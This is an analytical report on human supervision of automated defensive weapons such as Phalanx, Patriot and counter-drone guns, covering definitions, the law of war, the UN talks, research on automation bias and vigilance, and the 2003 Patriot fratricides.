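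In 2016 the Dutch government, whose navy uses Goalkeeper, accepted its advisers' definition of an autonomous weapon. Under that definition, people decide to deploy the weapon, which then selects and attacks targets with certain preset characteristics, and they cannot stop the attack once it has begun. A gun that an operator can stop seems to fall outside the definition. The advisers still wanted people to have meaningful control, partly through planning, including choosing targets and deciding to deploy the weapon.

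The same gun in the same mode is therefore autonomous under the American directive, automatic under the older British doctrine, and probably not autonomous under the Dutch definition of 2016. All three countries allow their navies to use such guns. The labels matter mainly because each country attaches different reviews and promises to them, so a pledge never to build "fully autonomous" weapons may not affect close-in defence.

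### What the law of war asks of the person who sets the limits

The law of war has no separate rule for supervised weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises the general duties that apply to them, which are to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaty on these duties, counts violence against an enemy as an attack whether the force that uses it is attacking or defending. (The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law.)

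The rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. An incoming enemy missile is an easy case, but the gun only tests whether an object matches its filters. Whoever sets the filters has to know which civilian aircraft could pass them, and has to change the filters or the area of fire if an airliner might. A crew that never checked the local air routes could hardly attribute a mistaken attack to radar error.

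The law also limits the use of the threshold formula. The protocol requires anyone in doubt about whether a person is a civilian to presume that they are. Lawyers disagree about how much doubt this allows, but it is hard to see how a commander could lawfully fire at an object that is 90% likely to be an airliner because a missile, the other 10%, would do more harm. The formula is easier to defend when the object, if not a missile, would be a bird, a decoy or one of the commander's own aircraft. The principle of distinction doesn't protect a force's own pilots, who depend instead on the force's orders and procedures.

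Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Someone who approves a single shot can weigh its benefit against the danger from falling fragments, but someone who sets a gun for the night has to make that comparison for a whole class of shots. If a third of the incoming shells are heading for the empty end of an airfield, shooting them down puts the neighbouring town at risk for almost no benefit. Software that predicts where shells will land can exclude those shots, as Iron Dome's does.

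The duty to take precautions depends most directly on time, because it requires people planning an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. When a supersonic missile leaves 4 seconds until the last moment to fire, checking the individual track may not be feasible, but clearing the airspace an hour earlier would have been. With 59 seconds and a working camera, looking at the drone is generally feasible, and a commander who chose automatic fire would need another reason for skipping the check.

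The protocol also requires people to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. For a supervised weapon, this means that the information must reach someone who can stop the weapon. If an airport sends up a medical helicopter and its message goes to an office that cannot switch off the gun, the person at the gun's stop button may not know to press it.

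The 2023 directive places these duties on those who authorise and direct the use of a weapon as well as on those who operate it. A commander who sets careless limits therefore remains responsible for them, even if the operator had 4 seconds to correct them.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that government experts will instead spend two years developing an instrument and recommending whether it should be binding.

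About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a measure.

None of these reports mentions special treatment for defensive weapons. Anews defines the weapons under discussion much as the Pentagon does, so its definition also covers a ship's gun in automatic mode.

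The proposals that campaigners favour would still leave most close-in guns legal. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants bans on weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. A gun that fires only at incoming missiles doesn't target people, and its simple tests make it fairly predictable, so it would probably be restricted rather than banned.

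Since 2021, the ICRC has suggested restrictions on the kinds of target, the area, the length of use and the number of engagements, along with supervision that allows timely intervention. The crew of a well-run frigate already sets most of these limits. The proposals could be more restrictive for a counter-drone system that uses machine learning to recognise targets over a town, because its errors are harder to predict and civilians are nearby. They could also affect the automatic use of Phalanx against crewed boats, depending on whether negotiators count such a boat as an object or as people.

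### Drones in peacetime airspace

Forces defending a base in a country at peace have less freedom to fire than they would in a war zone. Most drones near the base belong to hobbyists, businesses or tourists, and the aircraft above it are civilian. American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one is ordinarily a crime, and jamming its radio link is usually illegal too.

Section 130i of Title 10 of the United States Code makes an exception that allows military personnel at the facilities it covers to track a threatening drone, warn its pilot, disrupt its control signal, seize it, or use reasonable force to disable or destroy it. The military must coordinate with the aviation authorities when its measures could affect other aircraft, for example when a jammer used to bring down a drone could interfere with satellite navigation for an airliner on approach.

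Directive 3000.09 has a different emphasis. It exempts autonomous jammers from senior review if they use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, whether or not an operator supervises them. Treating jammers differently from guns is reasonable over a battlefield, but a jammer can also be dangerous beside a civilian runway, where the rules on radio spectrum and air safety have to cover what the directive leaves out.

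On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of counter-drone equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* explains that commanders must weigh both the risk of delay and the risk of using a system, and that officials may grant temporary approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth had issued a corrected version.

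Reusing a review makes sense for the weapon's electronics but is riskier for its settings. A gun that is safe on a desert range needs different firing sectors beside an airport, even if the paperwork describes both uses as base defence. Reviewers would catch this only if officials treated the new location as a material change.

The memorandum speeds up permission to have the equipment. Existing policies on operational use, including those under section 130i, remain unchanged, according to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a Pentagon announcement reprinted by the St. Kitts Nevis Observer.

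Reaction time rarely prevents human approval in these cases. A drone that hovers over a fence for ten minutes gives the guards time to look at it, check its broadcast identity and telephone the airport. If it then dives at a fuel truck from 150 metres at 35 m/s, they have about four seconds, so they need to decide who may fire and in which directions while it is still hovering.

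## Why people monitor automated weapons poorly

No matter how carefully a captain sets a gun's limits, the operator still has to catch some mistakes, such as the gun engaging a damaged jet that returns below the agreed height. Noticing a mistake takes longer than pressing the stop button, and decades of experiments suggest that people notice mistakes unreliably when a machine does the work and is nearly always right.

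### What a veto requires

The table divides a veto into five steps. The times are rough guesses for an operator who is at the screen and has no other track to handle.

| Step | What the operator does | How it can fail | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees that the gun is about to engage | Attention has drifted, or is on another screen | 2 s |
| Understand | Works out which object the gun has selected, and why | Confuses two tracks with similar numbers, such as 7003 and 7033 | 2 s |
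| Check | Looks for evidence that the object is friendly or civilian | The evidence is on another system, or the operator never looks | 5 s |
| Decide | Weighs that evidence against the danger of not firing | Waits for certainty, or assumes the machine knows better | 2 s |
| Act | Presses the stop control | Presses it after the first shells have left | 0.5 s |

These times add up to 11.5 seconds. If the gun opens fire at 2 kilometres and the system recognises a friendly jet at 5 kilometres, closing at 300 m/s, the operator has only 10 seconds to save it, so the veto comes too late even if every step goes well. If the system recognises a friendly drone at 4 kilometres, flying at 50 m/s, the operator has 40 seconds and could look elsewhere for 28 of them and still save it.

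Any of the five steps in a veto can also fail outright. If each has a 90% chance of succeeding once the previous one has succeeded, the operator completes the veto only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Making one step perfect raises this to 66%.

*Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* proposes measuring some of these intervals separately, including how long operators take to acknowledge an alert and how long they take to verify a target. That would be more useful than a single reaction time, which doesn't show how long each step took.

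An operator in approval mode needs the same understanding and evidence, but an on-screen request for consent makes the engagement much easier to notice.

Engineers call the veto arrangement "management by exception". Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who studies military automation, writes in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that Patriot missile operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution.

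### Attention fades within half an hour

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines on long patrols. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how long a radar operator's shift should be. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes how Mackworth's participants watched a 6-inch pointer on a clock-like device. The pointer moved in equal steps, and they had to report the occasional double step.

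In a two-hour experiment described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on tank crews and similar teams, participants' accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then more slowly. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Many later experiments also found a decline, with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes and all of it within 20 to 35 minutes. An operator on a four-hour watch would therefore spend most of the watch at the lower level of accuracy.

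Mackworth's participants still caught most of the double steps after the decline, but the double steps came several times every half hour. People detect rarer signals less accurately and more slowly. They also miss brief signals more often than ones that stay visible for a few seconds, which is a disadvantage if the whole engagement lasts four seconds.

Signal detection theory distinguishes between an observer's ability to tell a signal from the background and their willingness to report one. In many experiments, only the willingness declines over time. *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests that this may happen simply because participants learn how rare the signals are.

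A weapon operator could learn the same lesson, and the statistics would support it. Suppose a warning sign, such as an odd change of course, appears on 40% of the harmless tracks that the system has wrongly classed as hostile and on 2% of the truly hostile ones. If one in ten tracks classed as hostile is a mistake, a track with the sign has a 69% chance of being harmless. If one in 1,000 is a mistake, the chance is only 2%. By the threshold formula for firing, stopping the gun would then make sense only if a wrongful shot were at least about 50 times as harmful as a missed attack. Ignoring the sign may therefore be a reasonable bet, even though it will let the gun fire on the rare friendly pilot.

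Studies of more complicated tasks have had mixed results. When Jerison had people monitor three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and his colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, though participants missed signals throughout. Fisk and Schneider found that performance stayed stable once people had practised a task for several hundred trials and it had become automatic. A busy counter-drone screen may therefore hold an operator's attention better than a quiet one. But recognising a friendly aircraft among hostile tracks is unlikely to become automatic if operators almost never have to do it.

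A loud alarm when the gun selects a target would solve much of the problem of operators failing to notice the selection. It wouldn't show them that the gun has selected the wrong target, because software that could detect the misclassification could also correct it.

### Accepting the machine's answer

An operator who notices an engagement may still fail to question it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. This bias can lead the operator to approve a shot at a jet because the screen labels it a missile, or to miss a missile because the system never flagged it.

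Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, or checking a machine less than its reliability justifies. They found that complacency arises when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Counter-drone operators face these conditions when they also have to watch the gate cameras and answer the radio.

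*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of artificial intelligence in medicine, reports an experiment on automation bias in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

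*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two simulations closer to a weapon operator's job. Participants identified targets as enemies or civilian allies, received a robot's opinion and could then change their minds. The robot's opinions were random, yet people followed them often enough to lower their accuracy by about 20%.

The participants were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. This suggests that people resist bad advice more when following it would kill someone, which qualifies the usual account of automation bias. This resistance may protect a pilot whom the operator has already recognised as friendly. But the participants had made their own identifications before receiving the robot's advice. If a track appears on the screen already labelled hostile, the operator may never form an independent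 view.

Cummings argues that designers of military decision aids have to consider responsibility and accountability as well as usability. An operator who feels that the computer has already made the decision has less reason to spend half of a ten-second window looking for evidence against it.

### Losing track of the situation

*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) describes three levels of situation awareness: perceiving what is happening, understanding why, and anticipating what comes next. An operator who has watched software classify the evening's tracks may see only a symbol and a speed, whereas one who has classified them by hand may remember that one of the aircraft took off from a friendly airfield.

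In an experiment in the 1990s, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. When the program failed and people had to decide for themselves, those with poorer situation awareness took longer. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the program was working. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to the change from actively working on a problem to passively receiving the answer.

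The level of automation that works best in normal operation may work worst after a failure. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and David Kaber tested 30 people on a simulated control task at several levels of automation, with occasional breakdowns. People benefited most when the machine carried out the chosen actions, but this also made it harder for them to recover when the automation failed. Supervising a gun in automatic mode is even more demanding because, unlike a system that has stopped working, a gun that has misclassified a jet still appears to be working normally.

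With several machines, an explanation for each decision can add to the problem. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang showed 26 students recordings of simulated search missions in which several drones changed their behaviour and displayed their reasons. In one recording, a drone mistook a ball for a person and began to follow it. The researchers found that 83% of the students could not understand or validate all the events that happened at the same time. (That isn't a whole number of students out of 26, so a few presumably didn't answer.)

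These students had studied drone software and were watching recordings without having to control anything. But they were seeing the display for the first time, and a trained operator would probably follow more of the events. Still, checking the machine's reason takes time for each drone, so a supervisor who is supposed to check everything also has a queue of drones to work through.

### Not knowing which mode is on

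Mode confusion occurs when a person believes a machine is in one mode while it is in another. The person may then do something that would have been correct in the mode they believed it was in.

In 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg. SA Technologies, Endsley's company, lists the crash as a possible case of mode confusion, in which the crew mistakenly entered a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. The usual explanation is that the pilots wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees and turned the correct knob while the autopilot was in the wrong mode. At a typical approach speed, a 3.3-degree descent would have been less than 1,000 feet a minute.

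Mode confusion on a weapon is most dangerous when the operator decides to wait. If an unidentified jet appears and the operator thinks the gun needs approval to fire, waiting seems safe, but a gun in automatic mode will fire. An operator who wrongly thinks the gun is in automatic mode may not give the approval it needs during a missile attack, because they expect it to fire by itself.

Operators on a ship can easily be wrong about which mode a gun is in, because the mode can depend on the type of target and the sector. The gun may be on automatic for missiles and on manual for boats, or on automatic only within the 120 degrees facing the coast. If the captain widens that sector ten minutes before the watch changes and nobody tells the next operator, that operator will be wrong about where the gun is on automatic before any target appears. More practice at judging tracks would not prevent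 this mistake.

### Why a more reliable machine can be harder to supervise

Lyell and Coiera concluded in a 2016 review that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) quotes the review in a discussion of military decision aids.

Lack of practice at spotting mistakes is one likely reason. Suppose an operator supervises 50 actual or possible engagements per watch. If the software misclassifies one in 100, the operator sees a mistake every second watch on average. If it misclassifies one in 10,000, the average falls to one mistake in 200 watches, and many operators will finish a deployment without seeing any. In the vigilance experiments, people who first trained with frequent signals did better later, even when signals had become rare, which suggests that practice matters.

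More reliable software can still make the whole system safer, because the operator has fewer mistakes to catch. If the software makes a mistake in a fraction *e* of cases and the operator catches a fraction *c* of those mistakes, the fraction that gets through is

*e*(1 − *c*).

If the software makes a mistake in 1% of cases (*e*) and the operator catches 80% of those mistakes (*c*), 0.2% of cases end in an uncaught mistake. If better software halves *e* to 0.5% but the operator then catches only 40% of mistakes, that figure rises to 0.3%. If *e* falls to 0.1%, uncaught mistakes can't exceed 0.1% of cases even if the operator catches none. The concern is therefore greatest when modest improvements lead operators to relax much more than they should.

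Operators can also stop a correct engagement. Suppose the software is wrong once in 1,000 engagements, and the operator catches 80% of its mistakes but also vetoes 1% of the correct shots. Over 100,000 engagements, the operator would save 80 friendly or harmless aircraft and prevent the weapon from firing at 999 attackers. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the attackers are carrying and how many people are aboard the aircraft that were saved.

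Research on other kinds of decision supports this concern. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, cite a survey of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people and machines working together did worse than the better of the two working alone, particularly on decision tasks. Combining them reduced performance when the machine was better than the person, and improved it otherwise. Wilson and colleagues conclude that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. That goes a little too far, because a person working with a very good machine can do worse than the machine alone and still do better than the same person did with a poor one.

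### When automated aids help

Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison also sets a high standard. A defence force that has never trusted a machine to fire alone would want to know whether operators do better with the aid than without it. Several experiments suggest they can.

In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), twelve professional pilots flew a simulator while tracking, monitoring and attacking targets. In one condition, they did everything by hand. In another, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. In the third, the computer also released the weapon. The pilots made the largest tracking errors when they targeted manually.

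The experiment suggests that automation freed pilots' attention for flying, even when they kept the final decision. But tracking error measures how well they flew, so it doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong target.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that participants' accuracy in radiography rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. At those rates, the aid improves average accuracy if it is right more than about 26% of the time. Students gained 13.0 points and lost 9.6, so they would need an aid that is right more than about 42% of the time. Most useful systems are right far more often than either figure.

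These averages may hide the cases that matter most for a weapon. The same students became 3.4 points less accurate on images that showed disease, even though their overall accuracy improved. Similarly, an aid that improves many easy decisions about incoming missiles can still worsen a rare decision about an airliner.

Aids may help operators most when they are tired. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested automatic cues for spotting undersea threats. The cues didn't help alert participants detect or classify threats any better, but with the cues, participants' detection held up as they became fatigued. Fatigue also made participants more confident in their false alarms, so a tired operator's certainty that a track is hostile is a poor reason to skip the check.

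### From students to gun crews

Many participants in these experiments had no professional stake in the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Where specialists did tasks that matched their real work, the evidence was much weaker, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. (The survey's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten, so its counts are slightly off.)

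An operator with friends flying overhead has a much stronger incentive to check than someone who earns more by finishing sooner, which is a good reason not to apply figures from online workers to naval gun crews. But wrong suggestions also badly misled the radiologists reading mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' study. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that system interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

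Military experience may not protect operators from automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* argues from earlier research that officers could be especially prone to it. The paper adds that some procedures may instruct people to carry out a machine's recommendation without thinking critically about it. A crew that follows such a procedure will appear inattentive in an accident report, even though it did what it was trained to do.

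The experiments also differ from real watches in how often the machine is wrong. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), participants identified targets from a simulated drone, and one version of the AI gave instant cues that were right 78% of the time. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their later suggestions wrong. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, had 48 men watch a simulated automated radar display on which ten signals appeared every half hour. Researchers need frequent signals or errors to get results within an afternoon, but a gun crew might wait months for one. In this respect, the experiments probably make monitoring look easier than it is.

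Real crews have advantages too, including teammates, briefings and knowledge of the local air traffic, so error rates from laboratory experiments can't predict how often crews will miss a machine's mistake. The experiments are better evidence of what kinds of errors people make when monitoring automation, and these errors don't seem confined to volunteers. After Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, an American general complained of the crews' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation" (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*).

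## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot has a fuller public record of failed supervision than any other automated defensive weapon. Its missiles can reach aircraft tens of kilometres away, farther than close-in weapons can, and a battery defends an area such as an air base or a column of troops. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, had warned of such failures in 1992.

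### An automatic mode designed for nuclear war

Two soldiers control a Patriot battery from a cabin on a truck, where they watch the radar tracks. A command post links several batteries into a battalion, and an officer there, the tactical director, can order the batteries to engage.

Patriot's semi-automatic mode is equivalent to approval mode, and its automatic mode is equivalent to supervised automatic mode. In both modes, the crew can abort a missile in flight.

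Hawley (2017) recalls in *Patriot Wars* that an engineer at the main contractor traced the logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a system the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once a person had given permission to start, Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle.

That made sense for Safeguard, because no friendly aircraft fly at the edge of space and letting a nuclear warhead through would have been worse than almost any mistaken shot. Patriot works much lower, among friendly jets and airliners, where it is far easier to misidentify a track.

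When Patriot entered service in January 1984, the Army's official guidance was not to use automatic mode. Early studies had found the software "brittle" against aircraft, meaning it couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because the engagements were too fast and complicated for a person to control step by step.

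Bode and Watts cite official claims that Patriot destroyed 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel in the 1991 Gulf War, and a later congressional report that put its success rate below 9%. There were also anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. The Army still came out of the war confident in automatic mode. According to Hawley, it then reduced crews' training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers.

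### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait, after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent from about 18,000 feet (5.5 kilometres) when a Patriot missile hit it. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal, coming at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply, and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

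According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, the Patriot batteries' task in this war was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, so the crew was allowed to fire at the jet only because the software had labelled it a missile.

The inquiry traced the wrong label to very broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles. Programmers had based the criteria on the many such missiles available worldwide, rather than on those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met these criteria once it started to descend. Narrower criteria might have excluded the jet, at some risk of missing a weapon that nobody expected Iraq to use.

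A valid encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the engagement, but the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The ground crew had found it working when they checked it before the engines started. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, although a power failure might have disabled that mode as well.

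The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation as a contributing factor. The term here refers to a battery working apart from its headquarters, not a weapon firing by itself.

According to the inquiry, the crew launched the missile. Bode and Watts add that a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision. Neither source states the battery's control mode outright, but both describe a human decision to fire. If that is right, a rule requiring human approval would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew approved the shot.

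The sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The British inquiry gives about one minute, while Hawley wrote in 2007 that it was less than 10 seconds. The inquiry's figure is probably better, because its investigators had witness statements from both countries and shared information with the US Army, while Hawley gave his figure in a passing remark about the short time available against ballistic missiles. The two figures could also cover different intervals, with the minute starting when the track first appeared.

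On the British figure, the crew had about a minute, roughly as long as an operator has against a lone, slow drone. Lack of time is therefore a poor explanation for this loss. The crew could have asked the neighbouring battery about the track. They could also have waited, since the inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting was dangerous if the missile was real, but the crew had been trained to fire early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

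### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and attacked it. Bode and Watts write that he destroyed the battery, while the Defense Science Board mentions only that the aircraft fired on it.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any further shots. They left the batteries in automatic mode against ballistic missiles but ordered their launchers put on standby. The software could still select a target, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. The order to do so was therefore a form of approval to fire, although it sounded like an order to prepare to fire.

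Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White and another F/A-18 pilot were near Karbala in central Iraq. White knew Patriot was a danger and had recently emailed his mother about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries". On the ground, the screens showed a ballistic missile heading for one of the forward batteries.

According to Hawley, the tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the batteries to prepare. He either didn't know that they were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. This kind of error, called mode confusion, also affects pilots. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready, killing White.

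Riggs (2004) gives a similar account in *Blue On Blue*. Riggs, a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion earlier in the war, cites unnamed sources who said that the order to ready the launchers set off an automated launch of two missiles. But according to US Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the command centre ordered the launch. Central Command may have been describing what the order caused, and Hawley what it was meant to do.

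They also disagree about what was on the screen. Central Command concluded that two batteries and the command centre had all mistaken White's jet for a missile. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference had produced a false track, and there was nothing at that point in the sky. As the interceptor approached, it switched on its own seeker to look for the missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

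If the track was White's jet, its speed could have shown the crew that it wasn't a missile. Iraqi missiles flew at up to three times the speed of sound, and Riggs reports that the crew could have seen the target's speed by pressing a tab on the display. The interceptors launched before anyone checked. But if the track was false, the computer may also have given it a believable missile speed, and checking might have made the crew more confident that they were tracking a missile.

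A battery about 100 miles farther south had time to check. On its screen, the symbol for the other F/A-18 changed from unknown to ballistic missile. According to Riggs' sources, the officers there had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the second pilot survived.

The matching reports from the two forward batteries and the command centre increased everyone's confidence more than they should have, because the batteries used the same type of radar and the same software. If two batteries each mistake a jet for a missile 1% of the time, and their errors are independent, both make the mistake only once in 10,000 cases. But if whatever fools one battery always fools the other, both are wrong once in 100 cases, and the second report adds nothing. An Air Force controller who had followed White's flight would have been a much better check.

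Investigators could not settle all of this, partly because none of the battalion's data recorders were working, according to Riggs. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptors after launch, by which point the board thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

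### Successes and shortfalls

Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Crews did not fire at another six because of where those missiles were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

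Two of the eleven engagements by American units, or 18%, were fratricides. The Army called that rate unacceptable. The board, looking only at missile defence, called Patriot's performance a substantial success, though it noted that the Iraqi missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, didn't break up in flight.

The coalition did not have to choose between preventing the three deaths and stopping the nine missiles, any of which might have hit a crowded camp. Working IFF on the Tornado would have saved its crew without letting any ballistic missiles through.

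The board identified three shortfalls. Encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The major air defence systems, including Patriot, radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships, did not reliably share and match their tracks, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation, displays and software were suited to a heavy missile attack but not to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

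Its remedies included better IFF, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and more operator control over what a battery does. More operator control wouldn't have been enough in the Tornado case, because the Patriot crew already decided whether to fire but lacked the information to decide well.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the war, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. With so few missiles among so many flights, even very accurate software would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it flags all nine missiles and also wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the sorties. The share of flags that are real missiles is

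9/(9 + 41,000*f*).

Nobody has published the actual error rate, so the rates below are illustrations. If *f* is 0.1%, there are 50 flags, of which 41 are false alarms, so only 18% of the flags are real.

| Sorties wrongly flagged | False alarms | Flags that are real missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 410 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 41 | 18% |
| 0.01% | about 4 | 69% |
| 0.001% | about 0.4 | 96% |

This 18% is the share of alarms that are real. The share of engagements that were fratricides is also 18%, but that is a coincidence. The same pattern appears in the actual losses, since Patriot shot down only one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties, yet two of its eleven engagements were mistakes.

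Testing is unlikely to reveal errors this rare. The board estimated that Patriot batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were 4.1 million, 41 false alarms would amount to one in every 100,000 observations. A test with 300 such observations would have a 0.3% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

If Iraq had launched a heavier attack of 900 missiles during the same month, and the software had flagged all of them and also 0.1% of the sorties, 96% of the flagged objects would have been missiles. Automatic mode would then have been much easier to justify, even with the same software and aircraft.

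Anti-radiation missile classifications were the least likely to be correct. American units engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, and the only object they shot down as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. A crew who knew how unlikely such an attack was would have had good reason to doubt the symbol on the screen.

A crew may be right to fire even when few alarms are real. An 18% chance of a real missile would exceed the 10% firing threshold in the earlier example of a warship and a two-seat jet.

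### Hawley's diagnosis

Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory in 2004 how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thought that boredom was a real problem, but that the Army had created several others through the system's design and the way it trained and assigned soldiers.

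The design gave operators few decision leverage points, or chances to influence an engagement. Hawley describes automatic mode as mostly all or nothing. A better design might let an operator hold fire on one doubtful track while the system continues to engage the others. Commanders improvised a leverage point by putting the launchers on standby, but this applied to launchers rather than individual tracks. Once a launcher was ready, the system could fire at anything it had classified as a ballistic missile.

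Training discouraged crews from using even the opportunities they had. Hawley wrote in 2007 that Patriot's culture emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but the crews' training and procedures didn't reflect this. Developers kept looking for technical fixes, while the Army assumed operators would make up for the errors and never tested whether they could.

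The Army's board criticised training that relied on rote drills instead of judgement, and called the system "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the key positions in the batteries and at the battalion command post.

Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic. Such a crew may have the authority to refuse a shot, but if they can't judge a track for themselves, they will approve whatever the system recommends, and the weapon will fire at the same targets as it would in automatic mode, a few seconds later.

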